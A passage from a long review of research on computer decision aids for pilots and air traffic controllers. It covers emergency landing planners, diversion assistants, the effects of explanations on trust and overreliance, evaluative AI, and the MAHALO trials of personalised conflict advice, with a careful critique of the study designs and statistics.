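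In mild weather the planner gave crews no measurable advantage, since a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and they found it without help. In bad weather it generally led to quicker decisions. In a few very difficult cases, crews using the plain list took more than 20 minutes because they had to look up one airport after another before they found acceptable weather, compared with four or five minutes with the planner. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the planner didn't help more when the damage was severe, perhaps because the adaptive controller kept the aircraft so steady that the crews had time to think.

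Several crews headed for the 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, although the planner ranked it low. Visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong wind almost straight across the runway, and nearly every attempt to land ended in a crash. The planner's top-ranked option had only 7,000 feet of runway but good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed safely.

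When pilots disagreed with the planner, the planner was sometimes at fault. The pilots preferred gentler turns and a longer final approach than it proposed, and they considered the roughness of the ground near the runway, which the risk model left out. The researchers concluded that the model also gave too little weight to crosswinds when the rudder is damaged, and to high touchdown speeds, which can burst the tyres. They wrote that if they repeated the work, they would have pilots fly many approaches to test the risk model before studying how the list affects decisions. They also warned that the sample was small, and that crews grew familiar with the scenarios and tired by the second afternoon.

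### Percentages and reasons

A code such as CE names a risk without showing how large it is. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) suggested that pilots in the Colorado Springs crashes might have chosen differently if they had seen the level of risk. They showed 12 commercial pilots simulated recommendations with no evaluation, with a number for the risk, or with the number and the reasoning behind it. Trust varied with the amount of explanation. In some scenarios, the pilots had different information from the planner, which is closer to real use than giving both the same facts.

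NASA meanwhile adapted the Emergency Landing Planner for use on the ground. In its research on flying airliners with fewer pilots, it imagined a "super dispatcher" who would look after several flights and find diversions for them. The program for this job, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, uses that planner's method to evaluate runways within 200 nautical miles.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested it in 2016 with 12 airline pilots in the dispatcher's role. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to land six aircraft in each. The researchers varied the explanation in three steps:

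- In the baseline condition, the pilot saw the recommended runway, its length, the type of approach and the distance.
- In the "value" condition, the display added a sentence that gave the chance, for example 55%, of landing successfully at the first attempt.
- In the "logic" condition, it also gave the reasons, stage by stage, for the flight there, the approach and the landing.

In every scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with an 80% to 100% chance of success. The best option for each of the other three had only a 40% to 65% chance. In all conditions, the pilots could look up the data behind the recommendation.

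*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the trust ratings from the same experiment, though it counts 13 pilots. Trust was highest with the reasons and lowest in the baseline condition, a statistically significant difference. Pilots trusted the bare recommendation less if they had already seen a version with explanations, so part of the effect may be disappointment at losing the explanations.

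Explanations also changed how much the pilots checked. They looked at the weather broadcast or the approach chart for about 62% to 65% of the bare recommendations, but for only 28% to 44% of those with a percentage, with or without reasons. How often they looked into other airports depended on the risk:

| Pilots looked into another airport | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option had low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
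| Best option had high risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The percentage accounts for nearly all of this. Adding reasons raised trust but hardly changed what the pilots did, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no part in the decision to check. When the percentage was low, pilots seem to have believed it but doubted that the planner had found the best airport available. One pilot later suggested what he thought was a better way for the program to decide, but it effectively worked that way already, and he had evidently not learned this from the reasons on the screen.

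Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition, and followed them less often when the risk was high. The abstract states that agreement also rose with transparency, but the test for that effect was not significant.

More seriously, the experiment included no wrong advice. The recommended runway was always the best by the planner's own calculation, even when the odds were poor. Less checking saved time and did no harm, as pilots in the Ohio State experiment came to no harm when the proposed routes were sound. It remains unknown whether the reasons would have helped anyone notice a faulty recommendation or made it more convincing.

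The planner's creators had not wanted to show its numbers to pilots, and in the original risk model a failed approach counted as a fatal crash. In the new display, as Lyons and colleagues explain, a 55% chance of success means a 45% chance that the crew will have to break off and try again, not a 45% chance of a crash. Neither of the two papers on this experiment reports checking these percentages against the results of actual or simulated landings. This matters because pilots who saw a high percentage cut their own checking by about half.

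### The program as a teammate

NASA's researchers use the term human-autonomy teaming for the broader idea that an operator should be able to work with a program somewhat as they would with a colleague. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues take three principles from this work: the pilot directs the interface, the system is transparent, and communication runs in both directions.

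The interface that Sadler and colleagues tested followed the first two principles fairly well. The pilot could ask the program to evaluate any runway, not just the recommended one, and made the final decision. The displays showed what the program proposed, why, and what was likely to happen next. Communication from the pilot to the program was weaker, since a pilot could question the ranking but not change what it was based on. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand asked to be able to do this, for instance to give more weight to crosswind or to the facilities at the airport. Many pilots also complained that verifying a recommendation was tedious because they had to open separate menus for the weather and the charts. In a later NASA comparison of ground stations with and without teaming features, participants generally agreed that the features helped them work with the program.

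Hentati and colleagues built a rerouting assistant around the third principle. Before the assistant proposes anything, the pilot chooses whether to prioritize passenger comfort, the airline's profit or "pilot cognitive comfort", which roughly means keeping the crew's mental workload low. The pilot cannot lower the priority of safety, which the screen shows as a fixed bar at 100%. Six airline pilots tried three versions of a mock-up, corresponding to levels in European guidance on AI, on a simulated flight from Marseille to Munich.

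As decision support, the assistant offered three routes that all served the pilot's first priority. As a cooperative assistant, it offered only one route when the threat was minor and otherwise worked like decision support. As a collaborative assistant, it offered two routes. One spread the losses on the pilot's other priorities as evenly as possible, and the other was chosen by weighing those losses against the gain on the first priority.

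On average, the pilots rated every form above 5 out of 10 for usefulness, with decision support highest and the cooperative assistant lowest. In interviews they said they liked having several options. They decided fastest with the cooperative assistant, and the researchers suspect that some accepted its single route simply because it was there. The pilots also found the priority "pilot cognitive comfort" hard to interpret, which makes it a poor explanation of a route even if the program did use it.

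The forms differed in both the number of routes and how the assistant was supposed to cooperate, so the ratings can't show whether pilots disliked the cooperative role or just wanted more than one route.

### Fourteen pilots and a map of alternates

The German Aerospace Centre, DLR, has developed a program to help with the facts, options and risks steps of FOR-DEC, the decision method that many airlines teach. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz presented it at the 2025 German aerospace congress in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*. The program ranks airports by five criteria: spare runway length after stopping, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind, and forecast thunderclouds. Its ranking method, TOPSIS, compares each airport with two hypothetical ones, an ideal airport with the best value on every criterion and a worst airport with the poorest values. An airport ranks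 high if its values are close to the ideal and far from the worst.

The prototype gives all five criteria equal weight, whatever has gone wrong. In the first of the study's two scenarios, the rudder jams on a flight from Stockholm to Rome and the aircraft can't land in a crosswind above 15 knots, so crosswind matters far more than distance. The prototype colours unsuitable runways red and shows the reason when the user points at one, but it still ranks the usable airports with equal weights.

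Fourteen pilots who held or had held an A320 licence took part by video call. They could not operate the software directly, and neither scenario was urgent. They rated most features favourably, but not a screen that compares airports using coloured bars. Most found it complicated, and four said the scaling made the bars harder to read. This criticism is important because the screen was meant to explain why the program ranked one airport above another. Thirteen pilots also said that the filter for airports suited to the airline didn't cover the airline's real needs, and suggested adding maintenance, medical care, ground handling and a second runway in case the first one closes.

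A study with six or fourteen participants can be enough to find such defects. If a third of all pilots would have trouble with a particular term, the chance that a random sample of six includes at least one of them is about 91%. When 13 of 14 participants find the same kind of information missing, a designer can add it without further statistics.

Such a study is much less useful for comparing versions of the prototype or groups of pilots. Paul and colleagues found no significant differences by age, rank or experience, but with 13 completed questionnaires they could have missed large ones. The volunteers had also expressed an interest in such research, and five had taken part in earlier DLR studies, so they may have rated the prototype more favourably than other pilots would. Above all, a favourable rating doesn't show that anyone chose a better airport.

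### Learning from what pilots choose

DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System also helps crews choose an airport in an emergency, and is a test bed for AI in the cockpit. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) reports that pilots found the system helpful and liked how it gathered information, added options and structured the decision. Djartov and Würfel plan larger studies and work on models that are easier to explain.

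*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares three models for predicting which airport pilots would prefer. The data came from a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. One model was a neural network, whose calculations people can't easily follow. The other two learned if-then rules. In the simpler version, each rule sets a lower and an upper limit for every factor, so a person can read it as "if the crosswind is below this and the fuel above that, choose the second airport". In the more flexible version, each rule covers an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted region in a 21-dimensional space.

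The ellipsoid rules predicted 86% of the choices correctly, the neural network 82%, and the simple rules, which a captain could read, 78%. Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that ellipsoids offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but acknowledge that such rules are difficult to interpret. A captain could do little with a 21-dimensional ellipsoid in an emergency.

The percentages also rest on fewer human decisions than they appear to. The researchers trained and tested the models on 7,140 scenarios, the number of ways to pick three airports from the 36 in the survey, but pilots had ranked only the original 12 combinations. A formula determined the preferred airport in the others based on their similarity to those 12. The results therefore show mainly that the models could reproduce the formula's output for new combinations of airports already in the training data.

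Even a model that perfectly predicted pilots' choices would not always give good advice. In the survey, spare landing distance strongly influenced how pilots ranked the airports, and in NASA's simulator several crews chose the longest runway and crashed. A model that learns from such preferences could recommend the same mistake. Its explanation, "this runway leaves the largest margin for stopping", would accurately reflect its calculation, and the crew would probably find it convincing.

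## An experiment with 32 pilots on diversion advice

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave pilots a faulty recommendation, which NASA's tests of explanations had not done. Their diversion assistant, which had no data on traffic, recommended an airport that looked good on every criterion in its table but was filling up with other diverted flights.

The researchers also asked whether an assistant needs to recommend anything. They compared recommendations with what they call continuous support, in which the computer points out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and leaves the choice to the pilot.

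### The simulator and the four groups

The 32 pilots came from four German airlines and took part one at a time. All but two were first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours, and half had carried out no more than one diversion. They flew an Airbus A320 in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator, with a sidestick, throttles and copies of two cockpit control panels. The assistant ran on a tablet beside the simulator and received live flight data from it. The researchers had fixed the weather and the facilities at each airport in advance.

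Every pilot had the same map and the same table of nearby airports. The four groups of eight differed in what the computer added, and when:

| Group | Normal flight | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No assistant | Plain table |
| Recommendations | No assistant | Ranked table, up to three airports marked, problems highlighted |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adapted to the emergency, no ranking |
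| Both | Table with possible problems highlighted | Ranked table, up to three airports marked, problems highlighted |

Adaptive highlights, for example, mark a crosswind of 16 knots after an engine failure but not on an ordinary flight.

The assistant ranks the airports by a weighted sum. It gives each airport a subscore for each criterion, such as fuel on arrival, multiplies each subscore by a weight and adds up the results. The subscores are piecewise linear, so their graphs consist of straight segments with different slopes. An airport loses more points for missing a requirement than it gains for exceeding it by the same amount. If a pilot requires 30 minutes of fuel on arrival, an airport that leaves 20 minutes loses more points than one that leaves 40 minutes gains.

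The researchers tuned this function by hand, without machine learning. They note that with so many criteria, it is still hard to see exactly why one airport ranked above another.

### Three diversions

Before the experiment, four other pilots discussed drafts of the scenarios so that the researchers could compare the assistant's choices with those of professionals. All 32 participants worked through three flights in the same order, thinking aloud.

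On a flight from Geneva to London, an engine failed during the climb. The assistant's first choice was Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. The researchers intended this recommendation to be sound so that the pilots would begin with some trust in the assistant.

In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the open sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich. The assistant ranked Casablanca first, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who saw no recommendation or highlights. The researchers had expected objections, because pilots in the preparatory discussion had preferred to stay in Europe. Fourteen of the 32 said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

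The last flight, from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, was about an hour from landing when a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. One pilot had told the researchers about a real diversion of this kind in which Hanover filled up. The pilots in the preparatory discussion brought up the traffic without being asked and considered Berlin, Dresden or Leipzig suitable instead.

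The researchers had told all participants that the assistant considered only what the table showed. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers replied, as a controller would, that Hanover was running out of capacity. Anyone who still chose Hanover had therefore not thought of the traffic.

| Choice | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
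| Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Nearly all the pilots came up with their own options on this flight, mostly by looking for airports they knew or asking which ones the airline preferred. This did not protect the group with recommendations, just as drawing a second route did not protect every pilot in the flight-planning experiment of the 1990s. The researchers told pilots who asked that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf, which may even have made Hanover more attractive.

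Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover although the assistant never recommended it. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking conditions of "medium to good", and the assistant highlighted this in red. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same words without the colour and dismissed them in a short comment or said nothing. One pilot with continuous support knew the runway was fine but found the colour hard to ignore: "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." A highlight can therefore influence a pilot's choice much as a recommendation does, especially if the threshold for showing it is too strict.

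### How much groups of eight can show

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as those in the baseline group. The 95% confidence interval for this relative risk runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.02 that chance alone would produce a gap this large in the expected direction. The researchers used this one-sided test because they assumed beforehand that AI support would increase overreliance. The usual two-sided test gives 0.04, still below the conventional limit of 0.05.

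If two pilots in the baseline group, rather than one, had chosen Hanover, the one-sided probability would have been 0.07.

The evidence that continuous support reduces overreliance is much weaker. The relative risk compared with the baseline was 4 for continuous support and 3 for the combined version, and neither increase was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues did not test either version against recommendations alone. By the same one-sided test, a difference as large as that between six and four would arise by chance about 30% of the time, and one as large as that between six and three about 16% of the time.

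The reasons pilots gave also make the contrast smaller. Of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover, five mentioned the traffic, while two preferred Berlin because it was closer. Two pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, as did three with continuous support and five with both, so the combined version did as well as the baseline by this measure.

The result also comes from a single faulty recommendation in one scenario, and each pilot worked alone in a cockpit that normally has two. A second pilot might have asked about the traffic. In a real flight, the controller would probably have told a crew heading for Hanover that the airport was filling up, although by then the crew might have used fuel they needed to reach another airport.

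### Recommendations were not the fastest

The researchers measured decision time from the moment the pilot opened the assistant, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport.

| Flight | Time pressure | Main differences in average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Medium | Compared with the baseline: recommendations 85 seconds faster, continuous support 99, both 119 |
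| Heart attack | Very high | Both 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone |
| Hamburg closed | None | No clear difference |

The 85-second and 82-second gains are less certain than the other two because they are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the 5% level.

Recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support, because the pilots had to check them. On the flight from Tenerife, many pilots with the combined version had already planned for Casablanca in case something urgent happened. When the assistant then recommended it, they only had to confirm their plan, as six of the eight did. The measured time does not include this earlier planning, which they did in normal flight, when they had time for it.

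### Why the reasons would not have revealed the traffic

An invented example with three criteria shows how a weighted sum could have led to Hanover. A higher subscore is better, so Berlin does better on flying time because it is closer:

| Criterion | Weight | Hanover | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fuel on arrival | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weather | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
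| Weighted sum | | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The assistant could faithfully explain that Hanover ranks first because its better weather outweighs Berlin's shorter flying time. It could add the counterfactual explanation, also faithful, that Berlin would have ranked first if its weather subscore had been above 0.65.

Now suppose that the assistant also considers traffic, with a weight of 0.2, and that the other weights shrink to 80% of their previous values to make room. Hanover gets 0.1 for traffic and Berlin gets 0.9:

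Hanover: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70

Berlin: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82

Berlin now leads clearly, and a weight of only 0.06 for traffic would have been enough to put it ahead. As with forecast uncertainty on the flight to San Antonio, an explanation of the first calculation could not have revealed this, because that calculation did not include traffic. To notice that traffic is missing, the pilot has to compare the list of criteria with what he knows about the situation.

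The participants could see that list, and the researchers had told them it was complete, yet six of the eight with recommendations missed the traffic. Adding a line such as "traffic: not checked" beside the recommendation might remind pilots of the problem, but only if the designer had thought of the missing factor.

### What pilots asked, and how they negotiated

Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the assistant took into account. They asked, for example, whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria.

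Most research on explainable AI tries to explain how a program reached its result, but the pilots asked less about that than about whether the program's figures meant what they needed them to mean. A pilot who misreads "fuel at destination" can make a serious mistake even if the ranking is sound. The comparison with that research needs some care, because only 16 pilots had recommendations to ask about, and the highlights already gave them part of the answer.

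Some pilots edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed, which Zhang and colleagues call negotiating. Some did it because they disagreed with the preset criteria, others because the assistant hadn't recommended the airport they favoured. If removing or relaxing a criterion they considered unimportant made the assistant recommend their choice, they took this as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get the assistant to recommend his choice, and he reconsidered his decision.

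Five pilots said they valued being able to edit the criteria, which lets them correct an unsuitable one, such as the overly strict limit for wet runways. But if a pilot gets the assistant to agree with him by editing the criteria, that agreement is weak evidence that he is right. In the invented example, a pilot who prefers Berlin can delete the weather criterion, and Berlin then leads by 0.90 to 0.84. He would feel confirmed in his choice, which is right in this case, but the assistant still wouldn't have checked the traffic. A pilot who preferred a poor option could get the same confirmation.

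One participant suggested an empty column that pilots could fill in themselves. A pilot who had thought of the traffic could then have included it in the comparison.

### Starting from the facts or from the answer

People who receive a finished recommendation tend to reason backwards, checking the proposed decision for reasons to reject it, instead of reasoning forwards from the facts to the options and then to a decision. Zhang (2025) argues in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that backward reasoning gives the operator a second task. Besides deciding where to land, pilots have to reconstruct and check a decision they had no part in making.

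The recordings broadly fit this account. After the engine failure, every pilot in the recommendation group started from the assistant's top options, whereas those with continuous support more often came up with their own. On the Hamburg flight, three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves, and two of them were the only pilots in the group to consider the traffic. These two may have been more careful pilots, so this doesn't prove that forward reasoning led them to consider it.

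Continuous support also worked less well when events interrupted the pilots' preparations. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and the pilots' earlier understanding of the situation became outdated as the aircraft flew on. Before Hamburg closed, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing. After it closed, they needed a convenient airport nearby and had no urgent reason to land, so their plans no longer applied.

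Zhang's experiments with lay people suggest that explanations, which are often expected to make backward reasoning safer, help least when people most need help. In one experiment, 200 participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography with the help of an AI recommendation, which in one condition came with an explanation. The explanations reduced overreliance when the decision was easy, became less effective as it got harder, and tended to increase overreliance for the hardest decisions. Participants who had no idea of the answer had little to check the explanation against.

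### Evidence instead of an answer

A more radical proposal is to leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what he thinks is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you reasons for and against it. Miller argues that most decision support resembles Bluster and should be more like Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

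Miller argues that a recommendation encourages people to fixate on one option and look for evidence that supports it. Experts often draw a few likely options from experience and then test them one by one, so a program that supplies evidence for and against each option fits the way they already work. Miller also finds counterfactual explanations too limited, because they show the operator why another option is not the best but not what may be good about it.

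Miller intends evaluative AI for decisions that are infrequent and important and leave time to explore the options. The closure of Hamburg fits this description better than the heart attack. But evaluative AI would not have supplied the missing information, because a program with no data on traffic can't list traffic among the points against Hanover. At most, the pilot would have kept looking because the program hadn't given him an answer.

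In his thesis, Zhang describes evaluative AI as a proposal without working systems or experiments behind it, but there had already been a controlled test. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked lay people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their program measured how strongly each feature of the house spoke for each answer:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the answer is right ÷ probability of the feature if it is wrong)

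Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are less than ten years old, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so being less than ten years old counts as evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and counts as evidence against a high price.

One group of participants saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without the prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than either of the others and relied on the program less when it was wrong, but was slightly more likely than the first group to go against the program when it was right.

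This is encouraging, but guessing house prices demands little expertise and, unlike a diversion, doesn't put anyone in danger. Later work has looked at medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, points out that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It argues that the extra effort may be worthwhile when the decision is important and there is time to explore.

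Zhang and colleagues propose a broader alternative, process-oriented support, in which designers first find out what makes a decision difficult and then help with that. A doctor comparing possible diagnoses may need evidence for and against each one, as in evaluative AI. Pilots have more trouble collecting information from many sources under time pressure. Of the 32 participants, 30 considered the quick overview the assistant's greatest benefit, and even the plain table provided one. In process-oriented support, the operator can also adjust what the program calculates. A recommendation is optional and comes late, to confirm or challenge a decision the operator has already begun to form.

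### The case for recommendations

Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful, or asked for them if their version had none, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. A table with every detail of every airport can be overwhelming, and 14 pilots said that recommendations and ranking helped them focus on good options quickly. Four pointed out that AI can correct human errors, for example by drawing attention to a good airport that the pilot doesn't know well. A program also doesn't overlook an entry in the table under time pressure, as a person might.

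Those who objected worried about being drawn into agreement. One pilot imagined his own reaction as "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Some participants suggested showing the recommendation only after the pilot has decided. One compared this to a captain who waits to give his opinion until the first officer has spoken, because a first officer who already knows the captain's view is likely to agree with it.

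Pilots had already proved hard to satisfy on this point in the group's earlier interviews. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups, one that ranked airports and one that only gave hints about possible problems. Seven spoke well of the ranking. Five preferred the ranking mock-up overall, partly because it looked less cluttered, and two preferred the hints. Five would have liked a combination of the two.

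After the first three interviews, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that pilots seemed to prefer the hints, but the later interviews reversed this.

The interviewers also asked what pilots would do if the best-ranked airport lay in a no-fly zone that was missing from the program's data. The pilots disliked the question and refused to judge the program's trustworthiness in the middle of an emergency. They expected it to be reliable before it reached the cockpit. One said he wouldn't use the program at all if he had such doubts about it, because "then it occupies me more than making the decision myself."

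Yet six of the eight pilots said they would double-check the program's output, and five would first make a decision of their own. Zhang and his co-authors explain this apparent contradiction by suggesting that pilots want to use the program as part of their own reasoning and don't want checking its answers to be their main job. That is a fair reading of the interviews, but pilots would still need to check the answers, because no database covers everything that can matter in a diversion. One pilot, for example, mentioned an aircraft whose landing gear won't come down and asked whether the airport's fire service could lay a carpet of foam.

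Several pilots also wanted to use the assistant on ordinary flights, so that it would be familiar in an emergency. But regular use could lead pilots to rely on it too much. In another of the online experiments in Zhang's thesis, 47 people made 50 decisions with AI recommendations, and their overreliance grew over time, even when they worked in short sessions at least an hour apart. Zhang expects less of this with process-oriented support, because the operator still has to make the decision. The experiment with 32 pilots could not test that, since each pilot made only three decisions in a session of about 90 minutes.

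Pilots may also have a legal reason to follow a recommendation. One told Storath and colleagues that after an accident he could show a court a screenshot of the certified program's advice and say that he had followed it. The researchers point out that this could encourage pilots to follow the program when in doubt.

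## The MAHALO trials of personalised conflict advice

Pilots seldom have to divert, but air traffic controllers resolve conflicts routinely and form habits over the years. One controller likes to turn a single aircraft to pass behind the other, while a colleague turns both a little. A program could learn these habits from enough of a controller's past decisions and propose the solution she would have chosen herself. Alternatively, it could search for the most efficient solution and explain it to her.

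MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, compared the two approaches. The team asked whether automation should conform to the controller, be transparent to her, or both, according to *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the EU's public summary of the project on CORDIS. Strategic conformance is the team's term for how closely the program's solution matches the one the individual controller would have chosen. The team expected explanations to matter most when the advice differed from the controller's own plan, because she has little reason to ask why the program advises what she was about to do herself.

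### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The idea came from an earlier project, MUFASA. Its researchers recorded 16 professional controllers solving conflicts in a simulator, and later showed them the same traffic, disguised, with advice that appeared to come from a computer. Some of that advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own solution.

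Even so, the controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. The same team investigated why in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, considers three possible reasons: controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they may distrust machines, or the display may have made the advice hard to understand.

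To measure consistency, the researchers gave each controller the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Two aircraft, A and B, were crossing at right angles. Only six of the 14 controllers always acted on the same aircraft and left the other alone. But 11 were consistent in another way, because they always sent the aircraft they turned first behind the other one, or always in front. Whether a controller counts as consistent therefore depends on what the researchers compare. Asking the controllers didn't settle this, because seven had consistently sent A behind B, yet nobody named this as their preference in the questionnaire and four named the opposite.

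The evidence on distrust of automation was limited. Five experienced controllers were told that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation, and they accepted 19 of 20 proposals. They rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two participants said they accepted advice they disagreed with, which is another reason not to judge such a program by its acceptance rate.

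The trainees tried two versions of the display and accepted advice equally often with each. They accepted 14 of the 18 matching proposals (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%). Westin and colleagues present this as a replication of the MUFASA result, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Three sources of advice

MAHALO introduced machine learning and involved a larger group of controllers. The main account is *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues. Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of errors in their data and analysed the results of the other 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

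Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand: six traffic situations, six times each, rotated on the screen so that they were hard to recognise. In every one, two aircraft at the same altitude would have collided if nobody had acted. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- **Personal advice** was meant to match the individual controller. The plan was to train a neural network on each person's solutions, but there was too little data and the networks were unreliable. The researchers instead looked for patterns in the six solutions that each controller had given to the same conflict, and wrote the personal advice from those.
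- **Group advice** came from a neural network that did learn from data, namely the pooled solutions of many controllers. It sorted possible solutions into classes such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees to the right".
- **Optimised advice** ignored what controllers prefer. The underlying method treats other aircraft as if they were electric charges that repel the aircraft and its destination as a charge that attracts it. A learning program adjusted the method's settings, mainly how far apart to keep the aircraft and how early to act, so as to keep them separated with the smallest detour.

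The personal models were the weakest part of the experiment. Some controllers solved a conflict the same way all six times, but most varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance, so it was hard to identify a personal style from their six attempts.

The other two kinds of advice also differed between the countries. The researchers trained the Italian group network on 720 Italian solutions. For Sweden, they added the Swedish solutions to these, for a total of 1,296, so about 56% of the solutions behind the Swedish group advice were Italian. In Italy, the optimised advice came 20 seconds into the scenario and had a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, where the program selected from different settings, it came after 96 to 114 seconds and had a target separation of more than 10 miles.

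### From a line to a sentence

The simplest of MAHALO's three displays showed the advised heading as a line from the aircraft. The second added a solution space diagram, which shows all the headings and speeds open to the aircraft. The direction of a point from the centre is the heading, and its distance from the centre is the speed. Green rings mark the speeds. Red areas mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another one, and the controller can choose any point outside them.

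The diagram shows at a glance whether the advised heading is safe and which other turns would work, but not why the program selected that heading. The third display added a short text giving the target closest point of approach.

For the optimised advice, this text was faithful, since the intended distance was one of the settings that produced the turn. It was also very short, giving the controller the program's target of 6.6 miles but not the reason 6.6 was better than 8.

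The distance is a useful thing to know, because a controller can't easily read it off a line. If two aircraft fly at the same speed on a collision course and one of them turns, then, ignoring the time the turn takes:

closest distance = present distance × sin (half the angle of the turn)

When the aircraft are 50 miles apart, a 15-degree turn leaves about 6.5 miles between them at the closest point, and a 21-degree turn leaves about 9. If the controller waits until they are 30 miles apart, she needs a turn of about 35 degrees for the same 9 miles. The neural network for the group advice also worked from images of the solution space diagram. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes the diagram as a shared basis for advice matched to the controller and advice with an explanation.

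### What happened in Italy and Sweden

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports that the Italian controllers' sessions took place in December 2021 and January 2022, and the Swedish controllers' sessions in March and April. The controllers returned for the main experiment four to six weeks after their first session. An automated agent now handled the routine work, and the controller supervised it and responded to its advice on two of the six conflicts. Each controller saw every combination of the three kinds of advice and the three displays once for each of these two conflicts, for a total of 18 runs.

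Controllers could accept a proposed heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Italian controllers could not do this even if they thought the program had picked the wrong aircraft, so their acceptance of its advice is especially hard to interpret.

The researchers recorded these responses, how long they took, and how far the controller's final solution departed from the advice's target distance. Controllers also rated agreement, understanding, workload and similarity to their own solution.

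The display had no main effect on any measure. That is, when the researchers averaged over the kinds of advice, they found no reliable difference between the line, the diagram and the text. The kind of advice did matter, but in different ways:

| Conflict | Optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings | Advice that controllers changed least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 miles | Optimised above the other two | Optimised |
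| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | No clear difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | Personal, but no pairwise difference was significant |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | Personal and group |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers changed the distance in the optimised advice by only 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. They also rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, which was supposed to copy them. The simplest explanation is that the personal advice often didn't closely match how the individual controller would solve the conflict.

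In the second Italian scenario, agreement with the group advice rose as the display became fuller, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

### A controller who likes nine miles

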